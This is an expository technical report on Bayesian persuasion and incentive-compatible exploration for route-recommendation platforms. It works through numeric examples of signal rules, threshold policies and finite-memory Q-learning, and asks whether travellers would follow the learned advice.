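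In the earlier example with noisy reports, the safe road costs 0.7 and the risky road costs 0.5 on average, so a traveller without the app would take the risky road. When the platform sends her to test that road at an expected cost of 0.705, she takes the same road she would have taken without the app. The platform recommends the safe road only when the risky road's expected cost is higher. The optimal policy therefore satisfies the guarantee, even though the tester would have switched to the safe road if she had seen the reports.

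## How does this relate to Bayesian persuasion and the wisdom of the crowd?

Economists were already studying how to influence people by choosing what they learn when Li and colleagues applied the idea to roads. The theory of Bayesian persuasion describes how much selective information can influence a rational person making a single decision. In Kremer and colleagues' "wisdom of the crowd" model, people decide one after another, and each produces information for those who come later.

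### Persuading one traveller

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who wants a receiver to take a certain action and can influence her only through information. The sender first commits to a signal rule, which sets the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action she expects to be best for herself.

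Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of guilt and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

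The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose the sender owns a petrol station on the risky road and wants as many travellers there as possible. The safe road costs 0.5, and the risky road costs 0.9 when bad and 0.1 when good. The risky road is bad with probability 0.6, so its expected cost is 0.58 and a traveller with no other information takes the safe road. She would switch if she thought this probability was 0.5 or less.

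If the sender always reveals the risky road's condition, the traveller takes that road 40 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the sender recommends the risky road whenever it is good and in two thirds of the cases when it is bad. The sender then recommends it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. The road is bad in half of those cases, so its expected cost is 0.5, the same as the safe road's, and the traveller has no reason to refuse.

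| Signal rule | Share of trips on the risky road | Traveller's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0.50 |
| Full disclosure | 40% | 0.34 |
| Recommend "risky" in all good cases and two thirds of bad ones | 80% | 0.50 |

No rule can do better than 80 per cent. A traveller's beliefs after the possible messages must average out to the belief she started with, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Let P be the chance that she takes the risky road. Her belief that the road is bad is at most 0.5 when she takes it and at most 1 when she doesn't, so 0.6 ≤ 0.5P + (1 − P), which gives P ≤ 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes plausibility is the only limit that rational updating places on the sender, because some signal rule can produce any set of beliefs with the right average.

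Under the sender's best rule, a traveller who hears "safe" is certain that the risky road is bad, and one who hears "risky" is indifferent between the roads. She is no better off than she would be with no information, because the sender uses all of the information's value to get her onto the risky road.

All of this depends on the sender being able to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as it could through any other form of communication with the receiver, so 80 per cent is also the most that a sender who can't commit could achieve.

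### Why a recommendation is enough

The sender in this example sends only the name of a road. A real app could send a map, a probability or a list of recent reports, but the revelation principle implies that none of these would let it achieve anything a bare recommendation couldn't.

Suppose the app shows a green, amber or red light. Green appears 20 per cent of the time and means a 0.1 chance that the risky road is bad. Amber appears 30 per cent of the time and means a 0.4 chance. Red appears the other 50 per cent of the time and means a 0.92 chance. The traveller takes the risky road on green and amber and the safe road on red. If the app replaces both green and amber with the message "take the risky road", a traveller who sees it thinks there is a 0.28 chance that the road is bad, and she still takes it.

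This works in general because if road r is at least as good as road a after each of several messages, it is also at least as good on average over all of them. But a road that is at least as good on average can be worse after a particular message, as with the tester who would refuse if she knew her role. Extra detail can therefore stop travellers from following the advice, but it can't make any new pattern of choices possible.

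When a platform serves travellers one after another, the argument must hold at every step, and Slivkins proves that it does. If the platform replaces its messages to the first traveller with recommendations, she takes the same road as before and sends back the same report. The platform then has the same information when it advises the second traveller, and the same reasoning applies to each later traveller.

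Slivkins notes that the principle relies on commitment and on travellers who reason correctly. Bergemann and Morris add in their survey that it assumes the designer can choose which equilibrium people play. This assumption makes no difference with a single receiver but can matter with many, because a recommendation scheme might also have a bad equilibrium, such as one in which nobody tests the risky road and the advice never becomes informative. A designer who feared the worst equilibrium might then do better with messages that say more than which road to take.

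### Bayes correlated equilibrium

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) characterises every outcome that information alone can produce. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a rule for recommending an action to each player such that every player wants to follow her recommendation. The recommendations may depend on facts the players don't know.

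For one traveller with no private information, let ψ(θ) be the chance of road condition θ, c(r, θ) the cost of road r in that condition, and σ(r | θ) the chance that the rule recommends r. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every recommended road r and every alternative a,

Σ_θ ψ(θ) σ(r | θ) [c(a, θ) − c(r, θ)] ≥ 0.

This is the obedience condition multiplied by the probability of hearing r. With several travellers, the rule recommends a combination of roads, and the sum also covers the other travellers' advice and any private information the travellers have.

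In the petrol station example, let p_B and p_G be the chances that the rule recommends the risky road when it is bad and when it is good. The condition for following "risky" is

0.6 × p_B × (0.9 − 0.5) ≤ 0.4 × p_G × (0.5 − 0.1),

or p_B ≤ (2/3) p_G. The condition for following "safe" then holds automatically. On a graph with p_B and p_G as its axes, the rules that travellers will obey form a triangle. Its corners are no information (0, 0), full disclosure (0, 1) and the petrol station's favourite rule (2/3, 1). Because the conditions are linear in the probabilities, a designer can find the best rule by linear programming even in much larger problems.

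The triangle is the same whatever the sender wants, and the sender's goal only determines which point in it the sender chooses. The petrol station chooses (2/3, 1). A platform that wanted to minimise this one traveller's cost would choose full disclosure, which lowers her cost to 0.34. Without congestion, a benevolent platform would therefore have no reason to hide information if there were only one trip. It hides information because later travellers will use her report.

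Bayesian persuasion is the special case of Bayes correlated equilibrium with one receiver who has no private information. Aumann's correlated equilibrium is another special case, in which the players know everything relevant to their payoffs except each other's actions. Li and colleagues use Aumann's term for their result, but their travellers don't know the condition of the risky road and the platform has evidence about it, so their equilibrium is closer to the Bayes version. Bergemann and Morris show that the set of achievable outcomes shrinks as players get more information of their own.

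### Where a route platform differs

A route platform never knows for certain whether the risky road is good or bad, whereas the petrol station owner could see its condition. The difference is small. *Bayesian Exploration* describes a principal whose signal is distinct from the unknown state but correlated with it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that one can redefine the state as the best evidence the sender could obtain. In the two-road model, the platform's belief x can serve as this redefined state.

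The larger difference is that the platform's evidence comes from earlier receivers. If everyone so far has taken the safe road, the platform knows no more than the next traveller. In the petrol station example, she would then think the chance of a bad road was 0.6 whatever the platform told her, so she would always refuse the risky road. If the platform has just received a fully reliable report, it can persuade her to take the risky road 80 per cent of the time. Today's advice therefore affects how persuasive the platform can be tomorrow. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* treats each round as a persuasion game in which the history of earlier rounds is the sender's signal.

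Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender's commitment rules out babbling, because it fixes the meaning of each message. Commitment alone doesn't rule out babbling for a route platform, because the platform's advice also depends on whether earlier travellers complied.

### The wisdom-of-the-crowd model

Kremer and colleagues studied this chain of senders and receivers in a simpler setting than Li and colleagues' roads. There are two actions, described here as road 1 and road 2, with rewards R₁ and R₂. Nobody knows the rewards at first, but they never change, so one trip on a road reveals its reward. The rewards are independent, and everyone knows the odds of their possible values. Before anyone travels, road 1's mean reward, μ₁, is at least as high as road 2's, μ₂.

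T travellers arrive one at a time. Each knows her place in line but not what the earlier travellers chose or received. She wants the highest expected reward from her only trip. The planner sees every result, commits to a policy and wants the highest average reward across all T travellers.

The first traveller takes road 1, since no one has information to give her. Once travellers have tried both roads, the planner should recommend the better one to everyone else, because this raises their rewards and gives them more reason to comply. The planner therefore only has to decide who should try road 2 first, depending on what road 1 turned out to be worth.

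Suppose traveller t hears "road 2". An earlier traveller may have tested it and found it better, in which case she gains by following the advice. Or she may be the tester, in which case she gives up R₁ for an average of μ₂. She complies if

E[R₂ − R₁; someone has already tested road 2 and R₂ > R₁] ≥ E[R₁ − μ₂; she is the tester].

Here E[X; event] means the average of X over all cases, with X counted as zero when the event doesn't happen. The left side is the benefit of exploitation, or using what earlier travellers discovered, and the right side is the loss from exploration. With only two roads, the planner needs to check only this recommendation, which is for the road that looked worse at first.

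The second traveller's problem is ordinary persuasion, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to Kamenica and Gentzkow's work. Nobody has tested road 2 yet, so the left side of the condition is zero. The planner's only advantage is that it knows R₁. If it recommends road 2 both when road 1 was very poor and when it was fairly good, she can't tell which is true. The planner could do nothing in the icy road example because everyone already knew how good the safe road was, so the planner learned nothing from the first trip there that it could hide.

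### The threshold policy

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy divides the possible values of R₁ into consecutive intervals. The second traveller tests road 2 if R₁ is below a first threshold, the third tests it if R₁ is between the first and second thresholds, and so on.

Their proof considers a policy that breaks this order by having an earlier traveller test at some high values of R₁ and a later one at some low values. The planner can swap parts of these two sets that have the same expected loss from testing. The expected loss from each test is smaller when R₁ is low, so the part that moves to the earlier traveller covers more cases. In each of these cases, road 2 is also more likely to be better than road 1, and by a larger margin. The travellers between the two therefore receive better advice, everybody still complies, and the total reward rises.

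The planner should also test as early as it can. If a traveller would accept more testing, the planner can move some of the next traveller's testing to her, and the next traveller then gets the better road instead of an experiment. The planner therefore has each traveller test until she is indifferent about complying, and continues until no testing remains. Kremer and colleagues add that a planner with a limited budget for payments should spend it all on getting the second traveller to test more.

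### An example with numbers

In Kremer and colleagues' example, R₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 5, and R₂ anywhere between −5 and 5. These rewards can be read as minutes saved compared with a usual trip, so road 1 saves 2 minutes on average and road 2 saves none.

With open data, the second traveller tries road 2 only if R₁, the number of minutes road 1 saved, is negative. Otherwise she takes road 1, and so does everyone after her. If the planner hides the data, it can recommend road 2 to her whenever R₁ is at most 1. She then knows only that R₁ is between −1 and 1, so she expects road 1 to save 0 minutes on average, which is no better than road 2. Hiding the data therefore doubles the chance that she tries road 2, from one in six to one in three.

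The third traveller may benefit from the second traveller's test. If earlier travellers would have tested at every value of R₁ up to i, the next one can test from i up to j, where

(j² − i²)/12 = [216 − (5 − i)³]/360.

The left side is her expected loss from being the tester, and the right side is her expected gain from earlier tests. With i = 1, the gain is 0.42 and j is 2.46. Repeating the calculation gives the other thresholds. (Kremer and colleagues' own calculation gives a higher threshold for the third traveller and finishes the testing with the fourth. Their appendix leaves out the one-in-two chance that the second traveller's test shows road 2 to be no better.)

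The table assumes a very long line, so that a test is worthwhile at almost any value of R₁.

| Place in line | Tests road 2 if R₁ is | Chance of testing | Expected reward with hiding | Expected reward with open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Up to 1 | 33% | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | From 1 to 2.46 | 24% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | From 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | From 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
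| 6 | Above 4.45 | 9% | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 7 onwards | Never | 0% | 2.60 | 2.25 |

Travellers 2 to 5 expect a journey of exactly 2 minutes, the same as if they ignored the planner and took road 1. Like the petrol station owner, the planner leaves them with no gain from its information, but it does so to make testing possible. Travellers 2 to 6 would do better with open data. From the seventh onwards, every traveller takes the better road and saves 0.35 minutes compared with open data.

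In a shorter line, some tests are no longer worthwhile because too few people remain to benefit. With 100 travellers, the fifth would try road 2 only if R₁ was between 3.57 and about 4.07. If road 1 saved more than that, nobody would try road 2.

### Why the loss fades in a long line

Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of travellers who might have to test road 2 is limited, however long the line is. In the example, the tests from the third traveller onwards have a total expected loss of 2 minutes. The third traveller can accept 0.42 minutes of this in return for what she gains from the earlier test. Later travellers can accept more because the planner is better informed by the time they arrive, so a few people are enough to absorb the full 2 minutes.

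A planner who could give orders would have the second traveller test road 2. That traveller would expect a reward of 0, and everyone after her would expect 2.6. Compared with this first best, hiding information loses the whole line only about 0.23 minutes in total, because it delays some of the tests by a few places. The average loss per traveller falls in proportion to 1/T, from about 0.002 minutes in a line of 100 to 0.0002 in a line of 1,000. With open data, the seventh traveller and everyone behind her would lose 0.35 minutes each, however long the line.

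These results assume that one trip reveals a road's reward. When rewards vary from trip to trip, Kremer and colleagues give the same advice to a group of travellers and treat the group's average reward as the result of the test. The average loss still approaches zero, but the upper bound they prove for it falls more slowly, in proportion to (ln T)/T^(1/3). Later work extends the idea to more options. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018) finds that, in its setting, the planner should start testing an option only once it knows the results of every option that initially looked better. Other researchers have designed more general learning algorithms.

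### When travellers don't know their place in line

Few travellers know their exact place in line. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a traveller might know only whether she is travelling before, during or after the rush hour. They model this by dividing the line into blocks. Each traveller knows her block and thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in it.

Only the first traveller in a block should ever test road 2, since an earlier test gives the others better advice. Any traveller in the block who is told to take road 2 weighs the chance that she is the tester against the chance that she is benefiting from the test, so she is more willing to comply than a tester who knows her exact place.

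If travellers 2 and 3 in the same example can't tell which of them comes first, the planner can have the second traveller test road 2 whenever R₁ is at most 2.80, compared with 1 when she knows her place. If travellers 2 to 6 form one block, so that none of them knows her place within it, the planner can have the second traveller test the road whatever R₁ is. She expects to lose 2 minutes, while the other four expect to gain 0.6 minutes each, or 2.4 in total. A traveller who could be any of the five should therefore comply. With a block of four, the gains would total 1.8 minutes, less than the loss, and the planner would have to test less. In this example, uncertainty over five places is enough to reach the first best of a very long line.

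Kremer and colleagues prove that merging neighbouring blocks improves the outcome. If the whole line is one block, the planner can always achieve the first best, because travellers who could be anywhere in the line share the planner's goal of having the average traveller do well.

Leaving travellers unsure of their places in the order also has a drawback, because compliance may no longer be the only equilibrium. When travellers know their places, one can work out their choices in order. The first takes road 1, the second responds to a planner who knows R₁, and the third can predict what the second did. Apart from ties, this leaves only one outcome. In a single large block, travellers might all refuse road 2 because each expects the others to refuse it, as might happen with the risky road in Li and colleagues' model.

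### The same idea on a road that changes

In Theorem 9, Li and colleagues apply the single-block argument to roads whose condition changes. Their traveller arrives at a random time, so she too could be any one of the travellers, and the platform's best policy is at least as good for the average traveller as always using either road. They note that earlier work on the wisdom of the crowd did not include a condition that changes over time in this way.

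Kremer and colleagues' planner maximises a simple average, which is also what a traveller in a single block wants. Li and colleagues' platform discounts the future, so their proof has an extra step linking discounted totals to the average trip.

Changing road conditions also make it more important that travellers don't know their place in the sequence. When rewards are fixed, a single test is enough, so travellers who know their place cause only a limited total loss. When conditions change, the platform has to keep testing, and travellers who can tell when a test is due cause losses indefinitely.

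Travellers therefore have a reason to find out what the platform is hiding. Kremer and colleagues note a similar problem with blocks, since people might spend money or effort to learn their place. They suggest that a planner could instead use the policy designed for travellers who already know their place, which removes the incentive but loses some efficiency. In the earlier example with a safe road at 0.4, about 9 per cent of travellers are testers, and each could save about 0.2 by refusing. Knowing the platform's belief would be worth about 0.019 per trip to a single traveller, or 6 per cent of her average cost. She might not go to much trouble for that, but a website that published the information for free could end the testing.

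## Do travellers still follow the advice when the policy is learned and imperfect?

Theorem 9 applies to a platform that knows how the roads behave and can compute the optimal policy. A platform that has to learn from its users' trips will usually end up with a worse policy, and travellers may have good reason to reject its advice. Li and colleagues study this case with a platform that learns by trial and error.

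### Learning from the last K trips

The platform uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action to take in each situation without a model of how the situations arise. It keeps a record of the last K trips because it can't calculate a belief without q and the chances of a hazard. Each entry is a hazard, a clear trip or, if the traveller took the safe road, no report, so there are 3^K possible records. That is 3 when K = 1, 27 when K = 3 and 729 when K = 6.

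For each memory m and each road a, the platform keeps an estimate Q(m, a) of the discounted total cost of using road a now and choosing well afterwards. When a trip costs C and leaves the platform with a new memory m′, it updates the estimate:

Q(m, a) ← (1 − α) Q(m, a) + α [C + β min_b Q(m′, b)].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one trip moves the estimate. Suppose K = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the last trip on the risky road was clear, and the platform's estimate for using that road again is 3. The next traveller takes it and meets a hazard, which adds 1 to the total. The lowest estimate for the memory "hazard" is 4. This gives a total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for the trip, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 3.16. Once the estimates have settled, the platform recommends the road with the lower estimate.

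Standard proofs that Q-learning converges assume that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. A memory of the last K trips doesn't, because older reports also hold information about the road. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, prove that the estimates still converge if the road's hidden condition settles into a stable long-run pattern while the platform explores, every combination of memory and action keeps recurring, and the learning rate α is 1/k on the k-th visit to a combination.

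They also find that the estimates converge to the exact solution of a simplified problem, in which the hidden condition just before the remembered trips always follows its long-run odds. If the platform explores by choosing roads at random, the risky road is bad half the time, so each memory is equivalent to starting from a belief of 0.5 and updating it with the last K entries.

In the earlier example with noisy reports, the chances of a hazard are 0.9 and 0.1, a hazard causes a loss of 1, and q = 0.9. With K = 1, the memory "hazard" corresponds to a belief of 0.82, "clear" to 0.18 and "no report" to 0.5. The belief of 0.5 can be badly wrong. If the belief was 0.82 after a hazard and one traveller has since taken the safe road, the correct belief is 0.756, but the platform uses 0.5 because its memory no longer includes the hazard.

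A longer memory reduces this error. A platform with K = 3 forgets the hazard only after three safe trips, when the correct belief is 0.664, and one with K = 6 forgets it when the correct belief is 0.584. Kara and Yüksel give conditions under which the loss from a limited memory shrinks exponentially as the memory grows. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes a related result for long-run average cost, which matters to a traveller who arrives at a random time. Limited-memory policies can also be near-optimal on average cost if the best average cost doesn't depend on the starting state.

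The guarantees are weak for short memories. In the example, Kara and Yüksel's bound on the extra discounted cost is 200 times L, where L is the largest value of their measure of the error from forgetting. No policy can have a discounted cost above 10, so the bound is informative only if L is below 0.05, which corresponds to an average belief error below 0.025. Longer memories take longer to train because, as Kara and Yüksel note, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with K.

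### The experiments with two roads

Li and colleagues ran this algorithm for different values of K and compared the learned policy with the optimal one. By K = 3, the learned policy's cost was close to the optimum. They also checked whether a sophisticated traveller who knew the learned policy would follow its advice, and found ranges of c_M, q and β in which she wouldn't. These ranges shrank as K increased and were negligible at K = 6.

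The results appear in three panels, but it is unclear which parameter varies in the third because the text and the caption differ.

Li and colleagues conjecture from these experiments, but don't prove, that more accurate learning widens the range of parameters for which travellers obey, until in the limit they always do (Conjecture 10). The experiments also don't show why a policy can fail even though its cost is close to the optimum, so it helps to work through a failure by hand.

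### A policy that travellers reject

The following example is an original calculation, not one of Li and colleagues' experiments, and uses the same values as the noisy-report example. The policy recommends the risky road unless the last traveller met a hazard there. In that case, it recommends the safe road to one traveller and the risky road to the next.

Let a be the long-run share of all trips that use the risky road while it is bad, and b the share that use it while it is good. A safe trip takes place only after a hazard. The risky road is bad during that trip if it was bad when the hazard occurred and stayed bad, or was good and turned bad. The share of safe trips made while the risky road is bad is therefore 0.9 × 0.9a + 0.1 × 0.1b = 0.81a + 0.01b. By the same reasoning, the share made while it is good is 0.09a + 0.09b. The road is bad half the time, so

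a + 0.81a + 0.01b = 0.5 and b + 0.09a + 0.09b = 0.5.

The solution is a = 0.274 and b = 0.436. About 71 per cent of travellers hear "risky", and their expected cost on the risky road is (0.9a + 0.1b)/(a + b) = 0.409. The other 29 per cent hear "safe", and their expected cost on the risky road would be 0.724.

Travellers therefore obey this policy only if the safe road's cost, c_M, is between 0.409 and 0.724. Below that range, those told "risky" refuse, and above it, those told "safe" refuse.

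Suppose c_M = 0.38 and β = 0.9. A platform that learns with K = 1 and explores at random adopts this policy. It treats "no report" as a belief of 0.5, so it expects the next test to have a cost of 0.5, which is 0.12 more than the safe road. That loss seems worth accepting for the chance of finding the road in good condition. But under this policy, every "no report" follows a hazard, and the test's true average cost is 0.679. The policy's long-run average cost is 0.341 in the simplified problem but 0.400 in reality, which is worse than the 0.38 from sending everyone down the safe road.

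A traveller who hears "risky" has about a 41 per cent chance of being a tester. Otherwise, she is following a clear trip and has an expected cost of 0.222. Averaged over both cases, her expected cost on the risky road is 0.409, so she saves 0.029 by taking the safe road.

If everyone who is told to take the risky road refuses, every trip costs 0.38, so travellers are better off than if they had obeyed. But the platform then gets no reports from the risky road to help it find a better policy. Ramalingam and colleagues call refusal "catastrophic" for a learning algorithm that gets its data only through the actions of the people it advises.

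The policy fails because it retries the road too soon after each hazard. The table shows what happens if the platform waits for more safe trips first.

| Safe trips before a retry | Travellers obey if c_M is between | Average cost if c_M = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 and 0.724 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.366 and 0.683 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.342 and 0.654 | 0.361 |
| 6 | 0.309 and 0.603 | 0.355 |

Waiting for a second safe trip is enough to make travellers comply at c_M = 0.38. But a longer wait also lowers the upper end of the range of costs at which they comply. If the safe road cost 0.65, travellers would follow a policy that waited for one, two or three safe trips but reject one that waited for six.

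The K = 1 platform can also fail by recommending the safe road too often. Suppose c_M = 0.8. After a hazard, the risky road still costs only 0.724 on average, so a traveller told "safe" ignores the advice. The platform recommends the safe road anyway because, in the simplified problem, a trip on the safe road appears to reset the belief about the risky road to 0.5, as if the trip repaired the risky road. The policy's average cost is 0.522, compared with 0.5 for always taking the risky road.

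At β = 0.9, travellers do not follow the K = 1 platform's advice if c_M is between 0.350 and 0.409 or between 0.724 and 0.9. These ranges make up about 29 per cent of the possible values of c_M. Below 0.350, the platform stops testing and always recommends the safe road, which travellers are willing to take.

With c_M = 0.38, the platform adopts the failing policy only if the discount factor β is above about 0.76. Below that, it gives too little weight to later travellers for the test to be worthwhile, so it recommends the safe road to everyone. More patient platforms test more because they value information more, so their mistakes about the cost of testing are more likely to drive travellers away.

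### What matters is beating the fixed choices

These failures follow from the two-benchmark test. With two roads, travellers follow a policy's advice exactly when its average cost is no higher than that of always taking the same road, whichever road that is. The policy's distance from the optimum only indirectly affects whether they follow the advice.

In the earlier example where one trip revealed the road's condition, travellers followed a policy that cost 19 per cent more than the optimum, because its average cost was still below the safe road's. But if the best achievable average on another pair of roads were only 1 per cent below the safe road's cost, travellers would not follow a policy 2 per cent worse than the best, because the safe road would cost them less.

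Closeness to the optimum does limit how much travellers can gain by disobeying. Suppose that, in every situation that arises, the learned policy's discounted total cost is at most ε above the lowest achievable. The argument behind Theorem 9 then gives

g ≤ c_M + (1 − β)ε, and so p(r − c_M) ≤ (1 − β)ε,

where g is the average cost per trip, p the share of travellers told "risky" and r their average cost on the risky road. As ε approaches zero, the gain from refusing "risky", averaged over all trips, does too. The same reasoning applies to the other benchmark.

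In the failing example, p(r − c_M) is about 0.020, so ε must be at least 0.2. An individual traveller gains 0.029 by refusing the advice, about 7 per cent of her expected cost. Li and colleagues' sophisticated traveller acts on any gain, but real drivers might not notice this one or might not think it worth the trouble of choosing their own road.

A platform doesn't always learn better when travellers tolerate small losses. Chakarov and colleagues consider two groups of people. Those in the first may take any action that isn't clearly inferior given what they know. Those in the second, because of some friction, also settle for slightly inferior actions. They construct a case in which a planner can learn from the first group but can't learn well from the second, whatever it tells them. A traveller who tolerates small losses might therefore ignore good advice as well as follow imperfect advice.

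### Must better learning widen obedience?

Whether Conjecture 10 holds depends on what counts as better learning. If it means a lower long-run average cost, the two-benchmark test settles the conjecture for two roads. The benchmarks don't depend on the policy, so if travellers obey one policy, they will also obey any policy with a lower average cost.

The answer is different if better learning means a longer memory. The table compares the limits of Q-learning with K = 1 and K = 2, again calculated for this report with β = 0.9 and random exploration.

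| c_M | Learned policy, K = 1 | Average cost | Obeyed? | Learned policy, K = 2 | Average cost | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Always safe | 0.340 | Yes | Retry after two safe trips | 0.355 | No |
| 0.36 | Retry after one safe trip | 0.394 | No | Retry after two safe trips | 0.363 | No |
| 0.38 | Retry after one safe trip | 0.400 | No | Retry after two safe trips | 0.372 | Yes |

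Remembering a second trip solves the problem at c_M = 0.38, as the conjecture would suggest, but creates one at 0.34. At 0.34, the platform with the shorter memory gives up on the risky road, and travellers follow its advice to take the safe one. The platform with the longer memory can better exploit a run of clear trips, so testing the risky road looks worthwhile. But after two trips on the safe road, it still puts the risky road's risk at 50%, when the actual risk is higher, and its tests lose more than they gain.

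At the lower end of the scale, the range of c_M in which obedience fails moves from 0.350–0.409 with K = 1 to 0.323–0.366 with K = 2. The new range is narrower, consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the failing ranges shrink, but it extends below the old one. Users who follow a platform's advice at one value of K may therefore stop following it after an upgrade.

How the platform collects its data also matters. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, show that when a memory leaves out relevant information, the estimates that Q-learning converges to depend on the policy used during learning. In the road example, the K = 1 platform values a test after "no report" at 0.5 only because it explored at random. If it mainly followed its own policy while collecting data, "no report" would nearly always come after a hazard, and the platform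 would learn the true cost of 0.679. At c_M = 0.38, it would then stop testing and send everyone down the safe road. After a long run of safe trips, the other road would have a 50% chance of being hazardous, and occasional exploratory trips would make testing look worthwhile again. A platform that kept retraining on recent data could therefore alternate between the two policies.

Sinha and colleagues instead propose letting the rule vary on a fixed cycle. In one of their examples, the best policy that uses the full history earns 10, the best unchanging rule based on the current observation earns about 4.02, and a rule that repeats every nine steps earns about 9.61. A route platform could use a cycle to space out its tests without remembering more trips. But a traveller who knew the schedule and the time could work out when a test was due, and would then refuse to test the route.

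### Three roads

Li and colleagues also extend the model to more than one risky road. In their experiments with three roads, travellers obeyed the learned policy for every K from 1 to 4. This looks better than the result for two roads, where short memories led to failures at some parameter values.

The finding that obedience held even at K = 1 must depend partly on the costs and hazard chances chosen for the experiment. If the third road's cost is so high in every condition that the platform never recommends it, the problem is the same as with two roads. With K = 1 and c_M = 0.38, travellers told to take the first risky road would then still refuse.

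With three roads, advice that beats every fixed choice of road is also no longer guaranteed to be worth following every time. In an invented example, the platform recommends a safe road and two risky roads, A and B, each a third of the time. The table shows each road's average travel cost after each recommendation.

| Advice | Cost of the safe road | Cost of road A | Cost of road B |
|---|---|---|---|
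| "Safe" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "A" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "B" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Travellers who follow the advice have an average cost of 0.3, which is lower than if they always took the safe road (0.4), always took B (0.4) or always took A (0.6). But a traveller told "A" can lower her cost from 0.3 to 0.2 by taking B instead.

The two-road proof doesn't rule out that a traveller could gain by going against the advice, even under the optimal policy. The proof compares the platform's policy with using one road all the time, which the platform could do without any reports. But a traveller who switches to B only when advised to take A relies on the reports behind that advice. If everyone switched, road A would produce no reports and the platform's advice would change. The platform therefore couldn't prescribe her switch to everyone with the same results, and the policy's optimality for the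 platform sets no obvious limit on what she gains.

Additional roads also make learning harder. If the platform records each trip as before, two risky roads give five possible entries per trip: a hazard or a clear trip on either risky road, or a trip on the safe one. The number of possible memories is then 5^K, or 625 at K = 4, compared with 81 for one risky road and one safe road.

### Building a margin into the advice

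Q-learning minimises total cost regardless of whether travellers would follow the advice. If they do follow it, that is because of the two-benchmark test or, with three roads, because the parameters happen to be favourable. Other researchers make obedience part of the design.

Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior belief and must estimate it from the receiver's choices. They show that even when the estimate is excellent, the best scheme for the estimated belief can perform arbitrarily badly under the true one. The optimal scheme often leaves the receiver exactly indifferent between following the advice and ignoring it, so a slight error in the estimate makes her ignore it.

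In the petrol station example, the owner's best rule leaves a traveller just willing to comply if she thinks the risky road is bad 60 per cent of the time. If she thinks it is bad 61 per cent of the time, she expects a cost of 0.508 when the owner recommends the risky road, compared with 0.5 on the safe road. She refuses, and the owner loses all his customers. If the owner recommends the risky road in only 64 per cent of the bad cases, down from 67 per cent, she is still willing to comply, to within rounding, and the share of travellers who take it falls only from 80 to 78 per cent.

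Li and Lin's general procedure, which they call robustification, works in a similar way. They shift the belief that each recommendation produces slightly towards one under which the recommended action is clearly best. They then adjust how often the sender gives each recommendation so that the beliefs still average out correctly. The receiver obeys the new scheme whenever the estimate is close enough to her true belief, and the sender's loss is proportional to the allowed error.

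A route platform could apply the same principle by testing a little less often than its learned policy would. At c_M = 0.38, retrying the risky road after three safe trips instead of two raises the advantage of following the advice "risky" over taking the safe road from 0.014 to 0.038. The average also falls, so the margin involves no trade-off in this case. At a higher c_M, though, testing less often could lead travellers to reject the advice "safe", so a platform needs a margin for both recommendations.

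The receiver may also try to influence what the sender learns. In Li and Lin's model, the receiver returns repeatedly and could misrepresent her belief to get better information later. A daily commuter might have a similar motive. Li and Lin's algorithm delays using each of her choices, so an impatient receiver has little to gain from a misleading choice that leaves her worse off now.

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) deals with a different gap in the sender's knowledge. The receiver sees a private signal, and the sender doesn't know how that signal relates to the state of the world. The sender therefore doesn't know which schemes the receiver would follow or how much a scheme would achieve, and has to learn from her choices over many rounds. A platform has the same problem if its users can see the weather on the risky road and the platform can't tell how they interpret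 it.

### Learning while people are deciding whether to obey

Margins of this kind protect a platform that has finished learning, but the problem is harder during learning. Kara and Yüksel's convergence proof requires the platform to keep trying both roads after every memory. If it did so by recommending roads at random, its advice would contain no information, and a traveller told "risky" would expect a cost of 0.5 on that road. She would take the safe road at 0.38 instead, and the training would produce no data. The platform would need old trip records, a simulator or users who didn't yet know that its advice was random.

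*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender and a receiver who both learn from scratch. Early in training, the sender's messages are mostly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. The sender then gets no feedback for improving them, and the two can remain stuck in this pattern, known as babbling.

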